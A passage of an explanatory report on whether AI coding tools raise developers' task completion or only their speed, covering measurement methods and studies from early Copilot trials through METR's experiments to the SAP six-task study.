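# Do AI coding tools improve task completion or only speed? Evidence on coding, debugging, testing and documentation

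## What it means to complete a programming task, and how studies measure it

AI coding tools are programs that write, change or explain source code in response to what a developer types. They run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. The best known are GitHub Copilot, which works inside a developer's code editor, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) cites a survey in which, by 2025, 84% of professional developers had adopted such a tool or wanted to.

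Most research on AI coding tools measures how much faster developers work with them. Speed is a separate question from whether developers finish more of what they were asked to do and whether the finished work is right. The tools often save time, but their effect on completion is unsettled and seems to depend on the kind of work. In some experiments people finished more with AI, in others about as much, and in at least one they finished less. Most of these experiments were small, and many used models far weaker than those of late 2026.

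### Kinds of work and forms of tool

"Finished" means something different for each kind of programming work, so researchers often set separate tasks. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) gave developers at the software company SAP six kinds of task: coding, debugging, code documentation, writing unit tests, summarising and brainstorming. Participants estimated that they spent 29% of a normal week writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests.

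Coding means writing a program, or a new part of one, that meets a given description. Debugging means finding the cause of a fault in existing code and removing it without breaking anything else. Researchers can run the result of either task to see whether it works.

Testing is harder to score. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code and compares the result with the right answer. A developer can write twenty unit tests that all pass and still miss a fault. Some researchers therefore put faults into the program on purpose (seeded defects) and count how many the participants find.

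Documentation is the explanation a developer writes for people who will use or change the code later. Summarisation means reading unfamiliar code and stating what it does. Running the program doesn't show whether an explanation is good, so somebody has to mark it. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, describes a marking key for a program that counts words. Participants got a third of the points for saying that it counts how often words occur, a third for adding that it prints each unique word, and a third for adding that it prints the count alongside. Researchers have to decide whether two thirds of the points counts as completing the task.

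The tools come in three main forms. One is in-code suggestions, which appear at the cursor while the developer types. Copilot shows them in grey italics (*The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, 2025), and the developer accepts or ignores each one. They arrive quickly and draw mostly on the nearby code.

A chat assistant answers written requests in a separate window. It can take in one or more whole files, but the developer has to copy the answer into the code and adapt it. In-line chat is an in-between version that takes requests inside the source file. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues counted it as chat.

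A coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands by itself over many steps. It might run the tests, read an error message, change a line and run the tests again. Copilot now offers all three forms, so "with Copilot" in a study's title gives little information about what the participants used. The form also affects how much checking the result needs, because someone who accepts suggestions one at a time has had the chance to look at each, while an agent can return several hundred changed lines that nobody has read.

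### Four measures and one invented example

In a hypothetical study, ten developers each have 30 minutes to add an export button to a small web application. Six submit something in time, after 14, 18, 20, 24, 26 and 28 minutes, and the other four run out of time. The researchers then run tests that the participants never saw, and three of the six submissions pass.

Suppose ten people each have 30 minutes to do a programming task, and six finish. The completion rate is the share of assigned tasks that participants finish, usually within a time limit, so here it is 60%. Correctness is whether a finished task passes an independent check such as tests, a proof tool or an expert's assessment. In this example, three of the six finished tasks pass. Time on task runs from starting a task to submitting it or running out of time, so the four people who ran out count as 30 minutes each, and the average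 over all ten is 25 minutes. Throughput is the number of tasks finished per week or month. A half-hour experiment can't measure throughput, so suppose these ten people finish a combined 40 tasks a month in their ordinary jobs.

A tool can improve any one of these and leave the other three where they were:

| | Finished | Passed the check | Average time on task | Tasks per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
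| No tool | 6 of 10 | 3 of 6 | 25 min | 40 |
| Tool A | 8 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 25 min | 40 |
| Tool B | 6 of 10 | 5 of 6 | 25 min | 40 |
| Tool C | 6 of 10 | 3 of 6 | 22 min | 40 |
| Tool D | 6 of 10 | 3 of 6 | 25 min | 60 |

Tool A helps two of the stuck developers submit in the last few seconds, and one of their two solutions works. They would have used the full half hour anyway, so the average time doesn't change. Tool B catches a mistake that two people would otherwise have submitted. Tool C lets each of the six finishers submit five minutes earlier but doesn't help the four who were stuck. With tools A, B and C, the monthly total stays at 40 because the reviewers can't approve changes any faster than before. Tool D is an agent that works on a second task in the background. Each task takes as long as before and is as likely to be finished, but more tasks are under way at once, and in this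 case the reviewers keep up.

Published definitions of completion sometimes combine speed and correctness. *Visual Notations in Container Orchestrations* (2022), an experiment on a graphical aid for setting up software, counts a task as completed only if the participant finished it correctly and in time. Under that rule, the developers without a tool completed 3 tasks out of 10, and under a looser rule, 6. Quality also covers more than correctness, since a change can pass every test and still leave a security hole. In *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) reviewed 24 studies and found that researchers also assessed security, maintainability and complexity, and reported both improvements and risks.

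### How a time limit turns speed into completion

Suppose the four developers who ran out of time would have needed 33, 36, 42 and 50 minutes. Now give all ten a tool that does one thing, which is to take a quarter off everybody's time. How many more tasks they finish depends on when the researchers stop the clock:

| Time limit | Finished without the tool | Finished with the tool |
|---|---|---|
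| 10 min | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 25 min | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 30 min | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 60 min | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With a 30-minute limit, the tool raises the completion rate from 60% to 80%. But everyone who finishes with the tool could also have finished without it in under an hour, so the higher completion rate only reflects faster work. The gain disappears if the limit is very short, because everyone fails, or very long, because everyone succeeds.

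Such a gain is still useful because people at work have deadlines too, but it differs from helping someone solve a problem they would never have solved. To tell the two apart, a reader needs to know why people failed. In *Visual Notations in Container Orchestrations*, only about half of the control group finished two of the tasks, while most of the group with the graphical aid did. Every failure came from the time limit and no participant submitted a wrong solution, so more time might have shrunk or removed the difference in completion.

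The time limit also distorts measurements of speed. Many researchers average only the finishers' times. In the example, that average falls from 21.7 minutes to 18.7, a saving of 14%, when the true saving is 25%, because the tool lets two slower developers finish and their times raise the average. If a tool instead left the six original finishers' times unchanged and helped two stuck developers finish at 29 minutes, the average would rise from 21.7 minutes to 23.5, and the tool would appear to slow developers down when it hadn't. Counting each failure as 30 minutes is better, but it still understates how long those developers needed.

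Feitelson lists the ways to handle failed attempts. Some researchers discard participants who fail, which is defensible only when the researchers expect everyone to succeed. Most ignore the time spent on wrong answers. The alternative is to treat that time as censored, a statistical term for a measurement that stopped too early. If a developer works for 30 minutes without completing the task, the true completion time is longer than that. Standard methods exist for analysing such data.

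A related problem arises when participants can skip questions or leave. *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?* (2021), an experiment on reading code, warns of survivorship bias, since stronger participants are more likely to answer the hard questions. If a tool keeps weaker developers from giving up, more of them will remain in the group using it, which will lower that group's average performance.

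### Who gets the tool, and in what order

Developers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, perhaps because they are keener on new technology or have more tedious work to hand off. Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the tool, so that skill and experience are balanced between the groups on average. The people who work without the tool are the control group. This balance is less reliable in small groups. If ten developers are split at random into two groups of five, the two best have a four in nine chance of landing in the same group.

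A crossover design avoids some of these problems by having every participant work both with and without the tool. Half start with it, half start without it, and then they swap. *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance* (2018) is a simple example that doesn't involve AI. One group worked in noise first and then in normal conditions, and the other did the reverse, with a 30-minute break in between. The score was the number of steps each person got right within the time limit. Because each person's results are compared with their own, differences in skill matter much less, and the same number of people produces twice the data.

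The drawback is that the first half can affect the second. People get better with practice, or get tired. Having some developers start with the tool and others start without it spreads those effects over both conditions. Carryover from one condition to the other is harder to handle. In a drug trial, doctors can wait for the first drug to leave the body, but a developer who has just seen a chat assistant solve a parsing problem still knows the method an hour later, when working without the assistant. That would improve the results without the tool and make it look less useful than it is.

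Researchers often leave such effects out of their analyses. In *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) checked 67 experiments, with a median of 21 participants, for four threats of this sort. The experimenters dealt properly with 29.5% of the threats and included carryover in the analysis in about 3% of cases. All of these papers cited guidelines on how to do this correctly, so the standard across the field is probably lower.

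### Reading an odds ratio and a confidence interval

Researchers often report completion as an odds ratio. Odds are the number who finished divided by the number who didn't. Suppose two separate groups of ten developers attempt a task. Without the tool, 6 finish and 4 don't, so the odds are 6/4 = 1.5. With it, 8 finish and 2 don't, so the odds are 8/2 = 4. The odds ratio is 4/1.5, or about 2.7. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means that fewer people finished with the tool.

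The chance of finishing rose from 60% to 80%, so it is 1.3 times as high. The 2.7 is a ratio of odds and does not mean "2.7 times as likely to finish". The practical effect of an odds ratio depends on the starting completion rate. With an odds ratio of about 2, a completion rate of 50% rises to 67%, but a rate of 90% rises only to 95%.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. For an odds ratio, the usual method takes the natural logarithm, adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), where a to d are the four counts, and converts back. With counts of 8, 2, 6 and 4, the interval runs from 0.36 to 19.7. The result is therefore compatible with a tool that multiplies the odds of finishing nearly twentyfold, one that does nothing, and one that cuts the odds by almost two thirds. With a hundred developers in each group and the same percentages,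 the interval would run from 1.4 to 5.0, which excludes 1, the value for no difference. An interval that includes 1 doesn't show that the tool has no effect, only that the experiment hasn't settled the matter.

### How often researchers measure completion

*The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) reviewed 39 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2014 and December 2024. Time to completion was the most common performance measure, used in 12 studies (31%). Nine studies (23%) measured "task completion and correctness", which the review treats as a single category. The review lists five studies under both measures and 23 under neither. By contrast, 35 studies used surveys, interviews or other self-reports.

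These are also studies of older tools, mostly ChatGPT (15 studies) and Copilot (14), from before coding agents came into wide use. "Time to completion" covers very different measures. Most of the 12 were laboratory experiments that timed people on set tasks, but one study measured the time from when someone reported an issue until someone marked it as resolved, and another estimated effort in person-days.

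Wittig and colleagues did a broader review that included preprints and industry reports from 2023 on. Their 45 papers used 187 different measures, typically about five per paper, and measures of time were the most common category. Researchers measured task completion time with clocks, agreement scales, percentage estimates and interviews. Wittig and colleagues conclude that such results can usually be compared by direction (faster or slower) but not by size.

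In the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity, results based on developers' perceptions were also more often positive (71%) than those based on objective measurements (55%). Some of that gap may come from the wording of questionnaires. A developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that their productivity stayed the same or that it fell, and the scale doesn't distinguish between the two.

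## Trials that timed developers, and what they recorded about completion

The best-known figures on AI coding tools come from experiments designed to measure speed. Some researchers also counted how many developers finished, or required finished work to pass a test, so their data provide evidence about completion too.

### Early experiments with Copilot

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked each to write a toy web server in JavaScript. The program had to read a text request and return the right file or error code. The researchers randomly assigned 45 programmers to a group that could use Copilot and 50 to a group that could not. Both groups could search the web as usual. The trial ran in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release, when the tool worked through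 in-code suggestions.

The programmers could see twelve automatic tests but couldn't change them. The clock stopped when a programmer first submitted code that passed all twelve, so finishing also meant the code was correct, at least by those tests. Finishers took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. The much-quoted 55.8% time saving comes from this comparison and has a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%.

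Thirty-five people finished in each group, or 78% of those with Copilot and 70% of those without. Peng and colleagues put the difference at 7 percentage points, with an interval from −11 to +25. The counts give nearly 8 points, possibly because they include only people who also filled in the exit survey. The odds ratio is 1.5, with an interval from about 0.6 to 3.8. The trial of 95 people showed a large time saving but was too small to settle whether Copilot helped people finish.

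The trial had no hard time limit, but the pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for finishing after two and a half hours. A programmer still stuck by then had little reason to go on, so some slow programmers may have left the task unfinished, much as they would under a time limit.

*Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) also tested Copilot, with less favorable results. Each of the 24 participants, almost all students, worked on one short Python task with Copilot and another with Intellisense, an ordinary editor feature that suggests only the next word or symbol. They had up to 20 minutes per task.

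| Task | Finished with Copilot | Finished with Intellisense |
|---|---|---|
| Delete two columns from a data file | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Save all the links on a web page | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Draw a chart to a specification | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| All three | 19 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

Participants failed to finish five tasks with Copilot and two without it. The odds of finishing with Copilot were therefore 0.35 times the odds without it, but with so few failures the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 2.0, even if the 48 sessions are treated as coming from 48 different people. Finished tasks took about a minute less on average with Copilot. If Copilot made no difference, a gap at least that big would occur by chance about half the time.

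The screen recordings show why participants failed. In three of the five failures with Copilot, the tool generated wrong code and the participant got stuck debugging it. Everyone else who failed, with either tool, lacked experience with the libraries the task needed. Twelve participants said they found Copilot's code hard to understand and change, and one threw away a whole generated function for that reason. Even so, 19 of the 24 preferred Copilot to IntelliSense, mostly because it gave them a starting point.

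The number of failures also depends on how strictly the researchers applied the 20-minute limit. The published times include three finishes between 20 and 24 minutes, one with Copilot and two without. A strict cut-off would have counted these as failures, bringing the totals to six with Copilot and four without.

Both experiments used a version of Copilot built on OpenAI's Codex model. According to figures that Vaithilingam and colleagues cite, Codex solved 29% of unseen programming problems on the first attempt. The results are now mainly of historical interest, although debugging someone else's incorrect code is still slow.

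### Passing the tests at GitHub and Google

GitHub, which sells Copilot, ran a larger trial and published it in November 2024 as *Does GitHub Copilot improve code quality?* The company recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and asked them to write part of a web server for restaurant reviews. About half, chosen at random, used Copilot. GitHub then ran ten unit tests on each submission.

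Developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten tests, a difference GitHub reports as statistically significant (p < 0.01). GitHub originally reported 56% (Visual Studio Magazine, 2024) and lowered the figure after removing an invalid submission. On its face, this is much better evidence that Copilot helped people get the work right than the 2022 experiments provided.

GitHub's finding that developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass the ten tests covers only the 202 of 243 developers who submitted valid work, 104 with Copilot and 98 without. GitHub doesn't explain what happened to the other 41 or how many of them had Copilot. Any who gave up also failed to pass the tests, so excluding them could bias the comparison in either direction. The 53.2% figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because it could describe a rise from 20% to 31% or from 60% to 92%.

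GitHub also refers, oddly, to "the 25 developers" who passed all ten tests and went on to review other people's code. If only 25 of the 202 had passed, a ratio of 1.5 could easily have arisen by chance. The result can therefore be significant, as claimed, only if many more passed and those 25 were some of them.

The developer Dan Cîmpianu criticized the trial on other grounds, as Computing reported in *Does GitHub’s Copilot AI really “improve code quality”?* He called the assignment simplistic and said the model had probably been trained on plenty of similar code. He also questioned the second half of the trial, where developers read and rated each other's code. GitHub states that at least ten people reviewed each submission, which would take at least 2,020 reviews, but it counts only 1,293. The "code errors" in those reviews were matters of style, such as unclear names and overlong lines.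 Cîmpianu admits to a bias against AI hype, but his arithmetic is right. The missing reviews affect GitHub's claims about readability, but not the unit-test result. The objection to the assignment matters more here, because a tool that helps people pass tests on a routine web application may not help on an unfamiliar problem.

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) looked for a task comparable to Peng and colleagues' web server but closer to a Google engineer's real work. In the summer of 2024, 96 Google engineers received an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines and had to turn it into a working service that logs a product's messages. Those with three of Google's AI features switched on were about 21% faster after adjustment for differences between the developers, though the confidence interval was wide.

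Paradis and colleagues counted the task as completed when all tests passed, which is a good definition. However, their outcome was time, measured until the engineer's last action in the editor. An engineer who gave up would also have a last action, so this measure alone can't show whether someone finished quickly or quit early.

### Pull requests per week at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) examined ordinary programming work over months, rather than a set task lasting an hour or two. It combined three experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran on their own staff, with 4,867 developers in all. The first began in September 2022 and the last in the autumn of 2023. Each company gave a randomly chosen group of developers access to Copilot before the others.

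Developers who used Copilot completed 26.08% more tasks per week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Most of the gain came from junior and recently hired developers.

Cui and colleagues use "completed tasks" to mean pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base that other developers review and then accept (merge) or reject. The number per week measures throughput. Calculating a completion rate would also require knowing how many tasks each developer took on, so the 26% increase is compatible with a completion rate that rose, fell or stayed the same.

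The 26% figure is also noisy for such a big sample. Before the experiment, the average Microsoft developer made 0.87 pull requests a week, and in most weeks a developer made none. At that rate, a 26% increase is about one extra pull request every four or five weeks. Uptake was also slow. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but the control group got access soon afterwards.

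Cui and colleagues compared everyone who was offered Copilot with everyone who wasn't, because many people ignored the offer and those who used the tool might have differed in other ways from those who didn't. They then scaled up the difference to allow for the people who never used it. If the offer raises pull requests by 10% and the share of people using Copilot by 40 percentage points, the estimated effect on a user is 10% ÷ 0.4, or 25%. Dividing by 0.4 also increases the noise in the estimate by the same factor.

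### METR's trials with experienced developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, objected to evidence from both pull request counts and set tasks. They point out that the number of pull requests can rise because developers split the same work into smaller pieces. They also say that set tasks are artificial, and that a basic web server probably resembles a lot of code in the models' training data.

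Becker and colleagues make the same complaint about *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models* (Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues, 2024), in which 24 participants did Python tasks with Copilot, with a chat assistant built on GPT-3, or with only a web browser. They summarise the result as a 65% increase in "the rate of task requirements satisfied". This measure is closer to completion than time taken is, but it counts parts of tasks, so people could satisfy many more requirements without finishing many more tasks.

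Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bug reports and feature requests, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each one. Because the list came first, they couldn't inflate the count by splitting up the tasks that were assigned AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

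Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

The standard for finishing was high. Developers worked until satisfied, submitted a pull request, made whatever changes the reviewer wanted and merged the result. Tasks had no deadline, so slower work lengthened a task rather than leaving it unfinished, and the 19% slowdown doesn't imply a lower completion rate. A small number of changes never got through review. Becker and colleagues filled in the missing review times with the average for the same condition, and other ways of filling them in made little difference to the result. This is a sensible way to handle missing times, but it means the analysis didn't treat failure to merge as an outcome.

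METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (a newer product with the old model's name) were spreading among open-source developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe what went wrong with it. The trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
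|---|---|---|
| 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the second trial doesn't establish a time saving. METR thinks there probably was one, and that the trial understates it because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. A growing share of developers said they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and some wouldn't take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged participation. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One described avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

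Agents also made tasks harder to time, because developers who worked on something else while an agent ran had to guess how much time to record for each task. METR calls its results "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up had grown since early 2025.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's published data, roughly estimates how much the tasks that developers withheld could matter. The time saving was 6% over all the tasks in the data, 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the data was missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the remaining half, which gave a saving of about 20%. As TFD says, this estimate depends entirely on that assumption, because nobody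 has data on the withheld tasks.

### Tasks left unfinished when AI was off limits

One of the lesser problems METR lists is that some developers were less likely to finish a task they had submitted if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks in that condition. METR gives no completion rates for either condition.

This looks like evidence that AI raises completion, and it is stronger because the tasks that had to be done without AI were chosen at random. However, the unfinished tasks probably have as much to do with what developers were willing to do by hand as with what they were capable of. The developers had a median of ten years' experience and had written plenty of software before agents existed. By late 2025 many had got used to working with agents, and one compared doing without them to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking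 an Uber. The developers also chose their own tasks, so they lost little beyond the $50 an hour by putting off a tedious one.

That distinction matters for the claim that AI lets people solve problems they otherwise couldn't, but it may not matter much to an employer, since work that nobody is willing to do doesn't get done.

Leaving unfinished tasks out of the average also distorts the measured time saving. If developers abandon their longest tasks when AI isn't allowed, the average time without AI comes out too low, and AI appears to save less time than it does.

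METR's method is less exposed to bias from dropped tasks than a plain average would be. In the first trial, the researchers adjusted for how hard each developer expected a task to be, and TFD interprets the second trial as using the same adjustment. If developers dropped only tasks they already knew to be long, the adjustment would remove most of the bias. It can't do much about dropped tasks that turned out harder than expected, or those where AI would have saved an unusual amount of time. Those seem to be the tasks developers would be most tempted to drop.

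METR has since tried other designs, including a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. It asked how much more value they created with AI and how much faster they worked. METR (2026) explains that the answers can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have spent the time on, such as a quick interactive display of their data. An experiment with a fixed task list would miss these additional completed tasks. The survey relies on self-reports, though, and METR's first trial is a good reason to be wary of those.

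The newest result comes from METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). Everyone had the same task, so participants could not withhold tasks that didn't suit them. They had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further on new data), and were randomly assigned to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, which makes it 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot compares the speed of two generations of tool. It yields no completion rate because the task has no natural end, since a script can usually be made to run a little faster.

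### Pull requests, reverts and releases in 2026

Workplace data from 2026 cover the agents that the older trials missed, but without random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

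The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting up their work. It is harder to say how much of the increase was due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, adjusting for company-wide changes in each month, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Light users gained nothing, and the gain in the company's older code was small enough to be due to chance.

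The closest measure to a completion rate in these data is the share of pull requests that were merged, which fell from 91% to 85%. Combined with the monthly averages, those percentages imply that merged pull requests per developer roughly doubled, from about 19 to about 38 a month, while unmerged ones rose from about 2 to about 7. The fall in the merge rate may have nothing to do with AI. At this company, pull requests labelled as AI-written were merged about as often as others by the same author in the same month, although earlier research that He and colleagues cite found lower acceptance for agents' work. The merge rate also leaves out tasks that developers abandoned before submitting anything. Those tasks would appear in the company's issue tracker, but He and colleagues had no data from it.

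Pull requests also became easier to merge. The share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. If that had let a lot of faulty code through, developers would have needed more reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes. Reverts per developer did increase, but more slowly than pull requests overall, so their share declined slightly. Developers were also not especially likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix in the next week or two.

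That is mildly reassuring. However, a revert happens only when somebody notices the fault, and that might take longer with fewer people reading the code. He and colleagues read the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that the figures could miss slower damage. They also found that bug-fix pull requests grew faster than the total (2.6 times against 1.8, at the April 2026 level of AI use), and couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

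Finished code is still some way from finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where much of the world's open-source software is kept. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. These are the combined effects of in-code suggestions, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work unattended:

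| Output per developer | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each step towards installable software. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the changes and prepare the release. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0 would mean not at all.

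An example shows how tight such a bottleneck is. With equal weights on X and H, the standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25 is

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If X and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling X raises it to 1.21. Even an unlimited supply of X raises it only to 1.26, unless people put in more effort too.

The table doesn't show that the completion rate fell, because a release can contain any number of changes, and 30% more releases could contain much more than 30% more finished work. Developers might also be using AI for small personal projects that they never meant to release. The data come mostly from public projects and leave out software that companies build for internal use. But if AI had increased finished products as much as it increased code, releases would have risen far more than they did.

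Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the extra software. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and to a lesser extent on Google Play, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of these stores. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps aren't very good or users haven't found them yet.

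## The SAP study: six kinds of task with and without Copilot

Most of the trials so far gave developers one kind of work or counted all kinds together. The SAP experiment gave the same developers six kinds of task and recorded whether they finished each one. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025) reports the completion results. The extended 2026 version adds the participants' questionnaires but no new completion estimates.

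Developers who used Copilot only as a chat assistant finished more often than developers who didn't use it. In-code suggestions made no clear difference. However, developers with access to Copilot chose how to use it, so chat use wasn't randomised.

### Who had Copilot, and when

The 22 participants worked at two SAP sites in California. Twenty were developers or senior developers, one was a quality specialist and one was a software architect. They averaged five to ten years of experience, and all used Java. *Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same group, dates the fieldwork to the second quarter of 2025. One person didn't follow the instructions, so the task analysis covers the other 21.

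Each developer had two sessions in a meeting room with the experimenter, on the first and last days of the study, and did their normal job in between. A session contained six tasks in random order: coding, debugging, documentation, unit testing, summarising and brainstorming. Each person therefore did twelve tasks in all, two of each kind. Only half of the participants ever worked without Copilot, and only in the first session:

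| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | No Copilot | Copilot |
| Group B | Copilot | Copilot |

This differs from a crossover design because nobody had Copilot first and lost it later. Group B still shows how much people improve through practice alone. Suppose Group A's completion rate rose from 70% to 85% between sessions, while Group B's rose from 80% to 85%. Subtracting Group B's 5-point gain from Group A's 15-point gain would give an estimated Copilot effect of 10 points.

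Brandebusemeyer and colleagues don't report that calculation, or any comparison of completion between the groups. They compared task times between the two sessions and between the two groups, found no statistically significant difference, and pooled all the data. They randomised the order of the tasks but don't explain how they divided people into the groups.

Pooling mixes the effect of Copilot with the effect of practice. Among the 21 participants, developers who weren't allowed Copilot made about 63 attempts, all in the first session. Developers who were allowed it made about 189, two thirds of them in the second session. By then everyone had done a round of similar tasks on the same unfamiliar laptop. The statistical model for completion has no term for the session, and a check on how long tasks took can't show whether people also got better at finishing them.

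The programming tasks came from HumanEval-X, a collection of short problems normally used to test AI models. The researchers picked problems whose code scored similarly on measures such as length, branching and depth of nesting. Tasks done without Copilot took 343 seconds on average. In the third of the tasks that involved no code, developers summarized an email and a recorded meeting, and brainstormed team-building activities and ways to make meetings more engaging.

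Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, with the chat set to answer questions. Participants could switch to other models, or to modes that edit files or work as an agent. The problems were short and had been public since 2023, so the model could probably solve many of them without much help. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues cite an earlier test in which ChatGPT alone produced correct code for 65% of the problems in HumanEval, the Python collection that HumanEval-X extends. A developer can sometimes finish such tasks by pasting in the problem and copying out the answer, which is much less likely to work on a large code base.

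### How the researchers decided that a task was finished

The researchers watched about 66 hours of screen recordings, using one label for completed attempts and another for attempts that were partly completed or not completed. All three authors reviewed the difficult cases.

The two papers call this measure "accuracy", but neither says how it defined completion for each kind of task. HumanEval-X includes tests for its problems, but the papers don't mention running them on the participants' code. The labels may therefore record that a developer produced a plausible answer and moved on, that the answer was correct, or something in between. Completion and correctness can differ considerably. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), only 24 of 37 completed database tasks were correct.

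Partial work was also grouped with failure, so a developer who wrote most of the necessary unit tests got the same label as one who wrote none. If Copilot helped people get from nothing to nearly finished, these data wouldn't show it.

Whoever labelled a recording could see whether Copilot was in use, so expectations about the tool might have influenced borderline labels. The papers don't report how often two people labelling the same recording agreed. According to the Hasso Plattner Institute's *Developers' experience of working with GenAI*, the research was a joint project with SAP, and one author heads Developer Experience at the company. Nothing suggests this affected the labels, but automated tests would have removed the doubt for at least the coding and debugging tasks.

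The papers also don't mention a time limit for each task or explain why people failed. Some may have given up, and others may have submitted a wrong answer without knowing it. A chat assistant that suggests an approach could help someone who is stuck, but someone who unknowingly submits a wrong answer needs a better way to check their work.

### Chat, in-code suggestions and the odds of finishing

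To estimate the effect of each form of Copilot, the researchers fitted a logistic model, which is a standard way to analyse outcomes with only two values. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of finishing:

log-odds of finishing = constant + form of use + kind of task + developer + individual task

The form of use is no Copilot, chat only, in-code suggestions only, or both. The terms for developer and task account for differences in how much people finish and how hard the tasks are. Without them, the model would treat twelve attempts by one strong developer as coming from twelve different people.

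Compared with no Copilot, using only chat added 1.19 to the log-odds, with a standard error of 0.448. This converts to an odds ratio of about 3.3 (e^1.19). The 95% confidence interval, calculated as 1.96 standard errors either side of 1.19 and then converted to odds ratios, is 1.4 to 7.9.

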